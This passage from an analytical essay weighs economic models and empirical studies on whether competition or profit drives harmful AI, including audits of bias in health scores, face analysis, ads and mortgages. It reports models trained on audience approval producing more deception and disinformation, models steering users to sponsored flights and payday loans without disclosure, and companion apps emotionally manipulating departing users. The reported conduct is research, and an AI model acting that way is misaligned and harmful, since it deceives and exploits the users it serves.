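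Dewatripont and Tirole show that the result still holds if firms collude on prices, or if owners care about the harm done by the whole industry and believe that someone else would cause the harm if they did not. They also cite a laboratory market in which competition did not reduce concern for outsiders. Firms may still provide too few safeguards. If α is zero, a firm provides only those that pay for themselves, regardless of how many rivals it has. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that monopoly owners deploy more harmful systems, but not against the claim that profit-seeking owners do.

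It also makes the owner's motives and the way the owner pays managers important. A manager who gives ethics a weight of α and receives a fraction ξ of the profit behaves like an owner whose ethical weight is α/ξ. Doubling the manager's share from 5 to 10 percent has the same effect on safeguards as halving the manager's concern for society.

α is fixed in this model, so the model does not describe Shleifer's owner, who cares less about ethics relative to money when profits fall. For that owner, α falls as competition increases. Which description is better is an empirical question about how real owners respond to losing money.

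Dewatripont and Tirole also assume that the cost of better safeguards rises in proportion to sales, which looks doubtful for AI because an audit of a model costs about the same however many people use it. Their more general formula depends on the extra cost per customer. Suppose an audit costs $10 million and the market has 100 million users. A monopolist would pay 10 cents per user, while each of five equal competitors would pay 50 cents. Applying the formula to AI is an inference, but it suggests that a large firm should be more willing than a small one to run expensive tests.

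An owner's discomfort with doing wrong may not grow in proportion to sales, because some people object to a practice in itself, regardless of how many customers it affects. For such an owner, the profit from the practice increases with the size of the firm but the discomfort does not, so the owner of a larger firm faces a greater temptation.

### Fixed prices and firms that must break even

Price cuts are essential to the irrelevance result, because they are how a competitive firm compensates customers for a safeguard they dislike. Some firms cannot change their prices. Regulators set the fares of taxis and the fees of some doctors, for example. For a group of identical firms with a fixed price, the condition becomes

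αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a) · η(p − c)/p,

where η is the percentage of customers a firm loses when its price rises by 1 percent. When firms choose their own prices, η(p − c)/p settles at exactly one and the earlier formula returns. When the price cannot move, more competition raises η, and customers' opinions of the safeguard count for more.

Suppose that both firms in the last example had to charge a price that gave them $100 per customer, and that the safeguard still drove away 10 customers from the firm with few rivals and 100 from the firm with many. The first firm would lose $1,000 and the second $10,000, so competition would discourage the safeguard. If customers liked the safeguard, the firm with many rivals would gain more customers than the other by adding it, so competition would encourage it.

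Free chatbots may be a case of this kind, though Dewatripont and Tirole do not discuss them. The price is stuck at zero, but each user may still bring the company money through advertising or a later subscription. Competition between free chatbots should then weaken safeguards that users find annoying, such as refusals or reminders to take a break, and strengthen those they want, such as privacy. The comparison is imperfect because a company can show fewer advertisements or allow more free use, and both work somewhat like a price cut. It fits best when rivals are already giving away as much as they can afford.

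Nonprofits face a similar difficulty if they charge only what it costs to serve a customer, because they have no room to lower their prices. If customers prefer a less ethical product, these nonprofits must relax their standards or lose customers to profit-seeking rivals. Dewatripont and Tirole find that when competition is mild, nonprofits behave at least as ethically as profit-seeking firms. As competition becomes intense, all suppliers approach the standards of the least ethical profit-seeking firm, and one such firm entering a market of nonprofits can be enough to lower standards across that market. A profit-seeking firm whose owners demand very high ethical standards can face the same problem, because it would have to sell at a loss to keep both its customers and its standards.

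Dewatripont and Tirole mention a study that fits this prediction. Nonprofit hospitals that faced more competition from for-profit hospitals tied their managers' pay and jobs more closely to financial results. This is evidence that incentives changed, but not that patients were harmed. Dewatripont and Tirole advise governments to influence firms' motives, through board membership or legal forms such as the benefit corporation, and to leave competition policy unchanged.

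### Safeguards that save money

Competition can lead firms to spend more on safety when accidents are expensive for the firm that causes them, as in Tsoy's model of travel agencies. An agency that trains its chatbot to make fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can take business from the others. If the agencies planned their spending together, they would ignore the part of this gain that comes from the others' losses, and they would generally spend less on safety than they do as rivals.

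The size of the effect depends on the number of agencies, m, and on how similar their services are. Tsoy measures similarity by γ, which runs from zero for unrelated services to one for identical ones. A reduction in an agency's accident costs is worth more to the agency than to the industry as a whole by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ).

With γ at one half, the factor is 1.33 for two agencies and 2.33 for five. When competition is strong enough, the agencies spend more than would be best even on Tsoy's main measure of welfare, which also counts consumers' gains from lower prices.

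But having more agencies does not make each one safer. In the same example, going from two agencies to five reduces what each gains from preventing accidents by about a third, because each has fewer sales to spread the cost of training over. In Tsoy's model, rivals are more careful than firms that coordinate, but each firm spends more on safety when there are a few large rivals than when there are many small ones. The travel-agency model assumes at least two agencies, so it does not directly compare competition with monopoly.

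Tsoy also considers adding more providers of the underlying language model. If switching providers is costly for agencies, competition lowers providers' fees but does not change spending on safety. When models are free for anyone to download, there is generally less safety training in total, because each agency has to do its own instead of a provider doing it for all of them. Neither result is evidence that breaking up a dominant provider would make its models safer.

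Tsoy and Shleifer both start from the principle that competition spreads whatever lowers costs. They reach opposite conclusions because the cost-saving practice is usually misconduct in Shleifer's examples and safety in Tsoy's model.

The best-known argument that competition reduces bias also depends on costs. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the economist Gary Becker pointed out that a prejudiced employer loses money by discriminating. Suppose it turns away people who would do a job for $180 a day and pays $200 a day to equally good workers from a group it prefers. An unprejudiced rival can hire the people it turned away, undercut its prices and eventually drive it out of business. A monopolist could keep paying the extra $20 out of its profits. Shleifer describes his analysis as closely related to Becker's. In both, owners give up profit for something they value, and competition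 makes this harder to afford, whether they value fairness or dislike a group of people.

Becker's argument gives the monopoly claim its clearest theoretical support, but only for bias that costs the firm money. Hiring software that rejects good older applicants leaves an employer with slightly worse staff. If better staff would be worth $50,000 a year and correcting the fault costs $20,000, competition favours employers who correct it. If the correction costs more than the better staff would be worth, as it may when good applicants are plentiful, competition favours employers who leave the fault alone. Competition can also favour discrimination by a business with prejudiced customers, since discriminating can increase its sales.

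The table matches each model to the part of the AI industry that comes closest to its assumptions. All the matches are inferences, even for models that economists built with AI in mind.

| Model | Key assumption | Who is more careful | AI market it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shleifer | Misconduct cuts costs, and owners pay for ethics out of their profits | Firms with profits to spare | Cheap applications that compete on price |
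| Choi and colleagues | Launching first wins a lasting share of the market | A monopolist, if that advantage is large; rivals may hold back if they can learn from each other's launches | Releases of new frontier models |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms split fixed resources between speed and safety | A few firms rather than many | Development of AGI |
| Polborn | The least careful developer sets the risk for everyone | A single developer; two rivals are the worst case | AGI development led by two close rivals |
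| Dewatripont and Tirole, flexible prices | Safeguards cost a fixed amount per customer, and firms can cut prices | No difference | Paid services with human review of each case |
| Dewatripont and Tirole, fixed prices | Firms cannot cut prices to keep customers | A firm with few rivals if customers dislike the safeguard; a firm with many if they like it | Free chatbots |
| Tsoy | Accidents cost the firm money | Rivals rather than firms that coordinate, and a few large rivals rather than many small ones | Customer service chatbots |
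| Becker | Discrimination costs the firm money | Firms with many rivals | Hiring software whose errors noticeably worsen an employer's staff |

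## Experiments on people and on language models

Shleifer's account predicts that people behave worse when they compete, at least if bad behaviour helps them win. Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts that the strength of competition often makes no difference. Experiments have given conflicting results for years. In a well-known study by Falk and Szech, more people gave up money to save a mouse when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later studies with other designs cast doubt on that result.

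### Competition and moral behaviour

Such studies may disagree simply because researchers design them differently. To test this, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, gave the same question to many research teams. Ninety-five teams each designed an online experiment with real money, in which some participants competed and others did not. The organisers chose 50 designs at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. A total of 18,123 people took part, about 400 per design.

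In one design, researchers measured how much participants exaggerated when reporting their own scores after five minutes of solving puzzles. Participants earned 10 pence for each correct answer they claimed, and those in the competitive group earned another 70 pence if they claimed more than a randomly chosen rival. In another design, researchers offered £10 to whichever of 25 competitors did best at a dull on-screen task, then asked everyone how much of a separate 50 pence they would give to charity.

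Across all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The average effect was d = −0.086, where

d = (average in the competitive group − average in the other group) / standard deviation,

and the standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another. If behaviour follows a bell curve, an effect of this size means that a randomly chosen competitor would behave better than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 48 percent of the time, when 50 percent would mean no effect. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

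The designs differed from one another by much more than that. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. Chance differences between participants added a typical error of 0.108 to each result. Someone who picked one design at random and ran it once would therefore face a total uncertainty of

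√(0.169² + 0.108²) = 0.20,

which gives a 95 percent chance of a result between −0.48 and 0.31. A single study could easily find that competition makes people a good deal worse, or that it makes them somewhat better. Recruiting more people would help only a little, because even an enormous sample would leave a range from −0.42 to 0.25. By the usual 5 percent standard, seven of the 45 experiments found worse behaviour under competition, two found better behaviour and 36 found no clear difference.

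The small average effect is somewhat uncertain. It was clear only in the half of the designs that other teams had rated lower for quality, although ratings and results showed no consistent relationship. In four designs, noticeably different numbers of people dropped out of the two groups. Without those four, the estimate for the remaining 41 was −0.066.

Shleifer's argument requires that misconduct improve a person's chance of winning, which it did in only 26 of the 45 designs. Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence that results differed between those designs and the other 19, but with so few designs they could have missed a real difference.

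The participants were strangers competing for small sums, and nobody played a monopolist. A person working alone for a fixed payment is a poor stand-in for a company with no rivals. The study is therefore only weak evidence against the monopoly claim.

### Language models trained to win over an audience

A company can put competitive pressure on software more directly than on employees, by training it to produce whatever wins customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small versions of two language models this way, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, which anyone can download. As in the chatbot advertising experiments below, the researchers applied the commercial pressure themselves. Such experiments show what models do when someone trains or tells them to serve revenue, but not how often firms choose to do that.

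The sales experiment had four steps:

1. The model read the description of a product on Amazon and wrote competing sales pitches for it, under instructions to stay truthful.
2. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, played 20 customers with different life stories. Each customer commented on two pitches and chose one.
3. El and Zou trained the first model to imitate the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.
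4. The trained model competed against the untrained original on new products, while GPT-4o checked the pitches for claims that misrepresented the product.

El and Zou repeated the procedure with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They summarise the results in these pairs:

| Task | Gain with the audience | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
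| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3% more sales" means that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch about 56 percent of the time. The social media figures are the only set that comes entirely from one model trained in one way. In sales, the version of Llama that gained 6.3 points increased its misrepresentation by 5.7 percent. The 14.0 percent increase came from the version that also learned from comments, which gained 5.9 points. In the elections row, the gain in votes comes from Llama, but the increases in harmful content come from Qwen.

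Most of the harms were also rare to begin with. Llama's 14.0 percent increase in misrepresentation was a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, or about one more misleading pitch in every 300. Qwen's disinformation on social media had a more serious increase, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts, but Llama's fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent after the same training.

To test whether simulated customers resemble real ones, El and Zou asked people to compare product descriptions by the original Llama and a trained version. People preferred the trained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly the simulated result. GPT-4o mini therefore seems to share people's taste in sales pitches, but this doesn't show whether it would punish dishonesty as they do. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.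 Simulated customers never receive the product, but a real customer might return the case, leave a bad review and shop elsewhere. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise invented claims.

The results also changed with the simulated audience. When GPT-4o mini received facts such as age and income instead of life stories, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose, on average by 18 and 19 percent respectively. Disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

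El and Zou describe their findings as a race to the bottom, but their experiment did not vary the number of rival firms. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its model on customers' choices in the same way. The findings are therefore more relevant to the claim about profit than to the claim about monopoly. They also show the danger of training on a proxy, because a customer's approval of a pitch is only a rough guide to whether the product will suit them. Training on real users' approval can go wrong too, as it did in OpenAI's over-agreeable GPT-4o update of 2025.

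When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because the company blocks training on election content. They found no comparable block for sales or social media.

### Advertising in chatbots

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) reports that the test covered US users of the free version and an $8-a-month plan, while more expensive plans stayed ad-free. The test had begun by 9 February, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). In May the company announced plans to extend it to five more countries, including Britain and Japan.

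OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) links the company's later move into advertising to internal documents projecting a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Google said in the same week that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. Google already showed ads in the AI-written summaries on its search pages.

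OpenAI promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Someone who asks for a recipe might see an advertisement for grocery delivery below the answer. Researchers have since tested chatbots that promote a sponsor's product in the answer itself. Their experiments indicate how much a company could gain by abandoning the separation, but they do not measure the effect of ChatGPT's advertisements.

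Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five frontier models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so people who paid no attention to the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

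| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

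Participants named any books they thought were promoted, and the detection score is the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. Moving from search to chat made little difference, but instructing the model to persuade had a large effect, with no significant differences between the five models.

The models persuaded people partly by writing 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They also often added warnings about the unsponsored books. These warnings had the strongest link with successful persuasion, but they may not have caused it, because the models controlled when they appeared. Outright false claims were rare.

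Labels and a warning lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, but this difference could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of about 10 points, so labels may have a modest benefit that was too small for it to detect. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of chatbot pricing, cites an experiment in which disclosing advertising made people trust an AI system less because it seemed less neutral. If this is typical, labeling advertisements honestly puts a firm at a disadvantage to less honest rivals. However, a March 2026 update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reports no effect on the company's measures of consumer trust.

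The harm in this experiment was slight. Participants did not pay for their books, and because sponsorship was assigned at random, the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, 30 to 39 percent of each group kept the book, with no clear difference between groups. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5 percent of the persuasion groups switched from the book to the money, compared with about 1 percent of the search group. The same influence would do more harm if the sponsored product were worse or more expensive.

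### Recommending the dearer flight

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models, each acting as an assistant on a travel website. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before users arrive, suggested favouring certain airlines but did not require it. A user then asked for a flight, and the model had to choose between a cheaper flight and an otherwise equivalent sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

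Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Commercial companies made all four models, so the profit motive alone cannot explain the differences.

A model that did well on one test could do badly on another. When users asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described a sponsored alternative more favourably. But when it mentioned one, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for GPT-5.1. Wu and colleagues found no false statements by any model about prices, flight times or stopovers.

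They also told models to act only in the customer's interest. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, often over 90 percent of the time. A well-meaning company that added such an instruction without testing it could make its product worse.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten downloadable models and two older OpenAI models from the original study. The downloadable models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time, and the OpenAI models 53.0 percent. The behaviour is common, but only three of the 12 models recommended that flight more than half the time, a much smaller proportion than in the original study.

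The website's profit did not seem to drive the models' recommendations. Raising the site's commission from 1 to 20 percent of the fare changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. The model apparently followed the company's hint when the user seemed able to afford the fare.

Exact percentages in this kind of research are somewhat unreliable, because another language model usually classifies the replies. GPT-4o judged that the ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time, while two other judges put the rate for the same replies at 65 and 71 percent. Maier and colleagues at first measured a rate of 4.7 percent because their limit on the judge's output cut off its verdicts.

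They also tested what users could do to protect themselves, by adding one short request to the user's message:

| What the user adds | Sponsored flight recommended, ten downloadable models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
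| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The request for a table worked best under all three judges. However, it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight was always more expensive, so the table may have contributed little. Asking the model to disregard the sponsors worked nearly as well, and is a fairer test because it leaves the choice of flight open. Users have to suspect a problem before they would make any of these requests. When the chatbot in the book experiment tried to persuade people without warning them, only 22 percent noticed any bias.

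The most worrying result came when Maier and colleagues instructed the models to promote payday lenders, which offer small, short-term loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts include any reply that named a lender, even to advise against it, although a check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings were uncommon. In Wu and colleagues' version of the test, GPT-5.1 recommended the loans 71 percent of the time. Maier and colleagues argue that someone in distress cannot shop around, so the developer's safety training has to protect them.

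### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot. They make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which tend to grow with engagement. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. Unlike the advertising experiments, it tested commercial products as released.

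GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each app, saying goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers then checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. They found it in an average of 37.4 percent of replies from five of the apps: 59 percent from PolyBuzz, 57 percent from Talkie, 31 percent from Replika, 26.5 percent from Character.ai and 13.5 percent from Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, but unlike the others, it also focuses on mental health, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of its legal form from that of its purpose.

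The definition of manipulation was broad, and the most common type included remarks a friend might make, such as "You're leaving already?" In three other chatbot datasets, users said goodbye in only 12 to 23 percent of conversations. If users of the five apps behave similarly, manipulative farewells would occur in roughly 4 to 9 percent of conversations, though people say goodbye more often in longer ones.

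De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on continued use by having 1,161 adults chat with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent an average of 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The often-quoted finding that manipulation can increase engagement 14-fold comes from this comparison, where the difference was about three messages and 82 seconds. Four other tactics, including guilt and pretending to physically hold the user back, had smaller effects.

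Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and some people replied to the other manipulative messages out of anger. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 for a neutral reply, 70 for an appeal to guilt and 74 for the pretence of physical restraint. The "one more thing" message, which kept people longest, averaged only 43, so it did not appear to make customers more likely to leave than a neutral reply did. These were stated intentions about an imaginary app, but they fit the prediction of Guerreiro and colleagues' model that market pressure works poorly against harms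 users fail to notice.

De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the companies intended any of this. The replies could come from developers' instructions, from training that rewards long conversations or, on Character.ai, where users create many of the characters, from users. But 200 short conversations per app were enough to reveal the pattern, so the companies could have found it with a similarly small test.

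## Outside audits of commercial systems for bias

The study of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues was an outside audit. To look for bias, auditors either give a product cases that differ only in race, sex or another group membership, or collect its past decisions. They then compare the results across groups.

The profit claim also depends on how much a bias earned or cost the seller. Auditors rarely see this and have to infer it from the nature of the business. Some biases increase a seller's income, some don't affect it, and some reduce it, in which case the seller would gain by removing them.

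### A health score trained to predict cost

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to decide who gets one. Such software scores about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used products, without naming its maker. They obtained the software's inputs and scores through a large academic hospital, and they knew what its maker had trained it to predict. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015.

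The bias arose in four steps:

1. The hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed extra care.
2. Need is hard to measure, so the maker trained the software to predict each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. Race was not among the inputs.
3. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include difficulty getting to appointments and less trust in doctors, so that Black patients received less care.
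4. The software predicted these lower costs correctly, and the hospital treated them as a sign of lower need.

The software showed little bias when judged by cost, the measure its maker used. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and care for white patients $4,995. But at the score that led to automatic enrolment, which only the top 3 percent of patients reached, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated an unbiased cut-off by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

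To test whether the proxy target was the cause, the researchers trained three new versions of the software on the same data, changing only what each version predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each version ranked highest.

| What the software predicts | Black patients in the top group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
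| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A hospital that switches from the first target to the last finds more of the sickest patients and fewer of the most expensive ones. A hospital whose contracts make it responsible for patients' costs may therefore have some reason to prefer the biased version.

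Human review did little to correct the fault. Doctors could decide whether to enrol patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2 percent of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent.

When the researchers contacted the maker, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and got the same result. Black patients in that group had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The researchers then began working with the maker, unpaid, on a better version for a future release.

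The maker was an industry leader, but its market position does not seem to explain the fault. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, reviewed the ten most widely used products and judged all of them by how well they predicted cost. Nonprofit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had developed similar software. Obermeyer later said that the manufacturer, hospitals, doctors and patients had all missed the problem, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*. The maker therefore probably lost no business over the fault, although it could have found the problem with data it already held.

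### Face analysis before and after public criticism

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. They used pictures of members of parliament from African and European countries. The worst products misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Kusner and Loftus suggest in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020) that when software does badly on Black faces, the developer probably trained it mostly on white ones.

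In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4 percent of these women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 percent.

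This is unusually good evidence that public criticism works, because it compares firms that sold similar products at the same time. But Amazon and Kairos may have been improving too, since nobody had tested them on these photographs before. The three named companies also knew what the test looked like and could prepare for it. Size does not explain the difference, since Amazon, one of the world's largest companies, lagged along with Kairos, a much smaller one.

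The corrections also made the products more accurate, which is what buyers of such software pay for. Overall error fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points at the named companies, so they could probably have gained by removing the bias earlier. Perhaps they had never measured their errors separately for darker-skinned women, or had measured them and thought that customers would not care. The audit does not show which explanation is right, but ignoring the errors because customers would not care became less plausible as a business judgement once the results were public.

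Police and border agencies mostly use a different technology, face recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests products that developers submit. In 2019 it reported that the rate of false matches, in which software mistakes one person for another, often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100 between demographic groups.

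Face recognition has become much more accurate since then. Slides by the NIST researcher Grother show steady improvement in the algorithms that one Denver company, Rank One Computing, submitted between 2017 and 2026. The measure is how often the software fails to recognise the right person when its overall rate of false matches is held at one in a million. This improvement does not show that false matches have become more equal across groups, because a product could keep to one in a million overall and still produce most of its false matches in one group. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists how both kinds of error vary with age, sex and race for each algorithm, in a table last updated in March 2025. Buyers can therefore compare products on bias as well as on average accuracy, which was hardly possible in 2018.

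Not every buyer is careful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face recognition by March 2026. Police held one woman, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Federal regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, citing higher rates of false matches in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. The ban applied to the company that used the software. Grother also warns in the slides that relying on old algorithms is risky. A developer's latest improvements don't help people whom an older version misidentifies.

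### Job and housing advertisements on Facebook

Facebook's advertising system shows a bias that probably increased the company's revenue. Advertisers choose who may see an advertisement, and Facebook's software then selects which of those people see it. By 2019 journalists and researchers had shown that advertisers could exclude people by ethnic affinity. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested whether the software would skew the audience even when the advertiser excluded nobody. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements and recorded who saw them.

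Each time a user could see an advertisement, the platform held an auction. The highest bid did not always win, because the platform also favoured advertisements that it expected the user to find relevant. Suppose that an employer offers $1 for each click on an advertisement for lumber jobs, and the software predicts that 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women will click. Showing the advertisement is then worth 2 cents when the user is a man and 1 cent when the user is a woman. If a rival advertisement is worth 1.5 cents in either case, the job advertisement wins every auction for a man's attention and loses every auction for a woman's. The software has turned a modest difference in predicted interest into complete exclusion. (These figures are invented and the real auction is more complicated.)

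Ali and colleagues gave all their job advertisements the same target audience and asked Facebook to maximise clicks. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for jobs at taxi companies. The racial makeup of audiences for housing advertisements also varied. These were the researchers' own advertisements, so the figures do not describe job advertisements on Facebook in general.

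Two further tests helped identify the causes. In one, the researchers made pictures of stereotypically male and female subjects more than 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. The audiences still differed, which means Facebook's software was predicting interest from the image itself instead of reacting to what users clicked. In the other, they ran identical advertisements with different budgets. The audience was more than 55 percent male on the lowest budgets and less than 45 percent male on the highest, probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women. An employer with a small budget could therefore reach fewer women without knowing it.

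A platform that charges for clicks earns more by showing each advertisement to the people most likely to click on it, and advertisers get more clicks for their money. Removing the skew would mean showing some advertisements to people less likely to click, so Facebook had a financial incentive to leave the system alone. This is an inference from how the business works, since Ali and colleagues did not measure what the skew was worth. A smaller platform that charged for clicks would have the same incentive, so the case supports the profit claim more than the monopoly claim. Advertisers were also poorly placed to object, because Facebook did not tell them the race of the people who saw their advertisements.

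Facebook responded more slowly than the face-analysis companies. When the US housing department sued it in 2019, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. It had already agreed, when settling earlier lawsuits, to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age or gender. But Ali and colleagues had found that ads reached skewed audiences even without such targeting, and Facebook changed the delivery system itself only after a later settlement with the US government.

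### Mortgage prices and borrowers who don't shop around

Mortgages offer the closest test of how market power and bias interact. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) studied American home loans for which a government-backed body bears the risk of default. Lenders passed some of these loans on to the government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs) Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured others. Because the lender bears little of the risk, creditworthiness gives it little reason to charge different rates to borrowers whom the guarantor considers equally risky.

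Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than other borrowers who posed the same risk, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Bartlett and colleagues put the cost at more than $450 million a year. US fair-lending law prohibits lenders from making credit decisions that disadvantage minorities on the basis of characteristics unrelated to creditworthiness, such as how readily a borrower compares lenders.

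An algorithm with no information about race can still produce a gap of this kind. Suppose lending costs a bank 6 percent, and its software can quote either 6.25 or 6.5 percent. Applicants who compare lenders will reject the higher quote, and the rest will accept either. In one neighbourhood, 70 of every 100 applicants compare lenders, and in another only 30 do.

| | Profit margin earned at 6.25% | Profit margin earned at 6.5% | Rate the software quotes |
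|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 compare lenders | 100 × 0.25 = 25 | 30 × 0.5 = 15 | 6.25% |
| 30 of 100 compare lenders | 100 × 0.25 = 25 | 70 × 0.5 = 35 | 6.5% |

If 20 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants live in the second neighbourhood, the average quote is 6.3 percent for white applicants and 6.4 percent for Black applicants. On a loan of $300,000, that is a difference of about $300 a year. (The figures are invented.)

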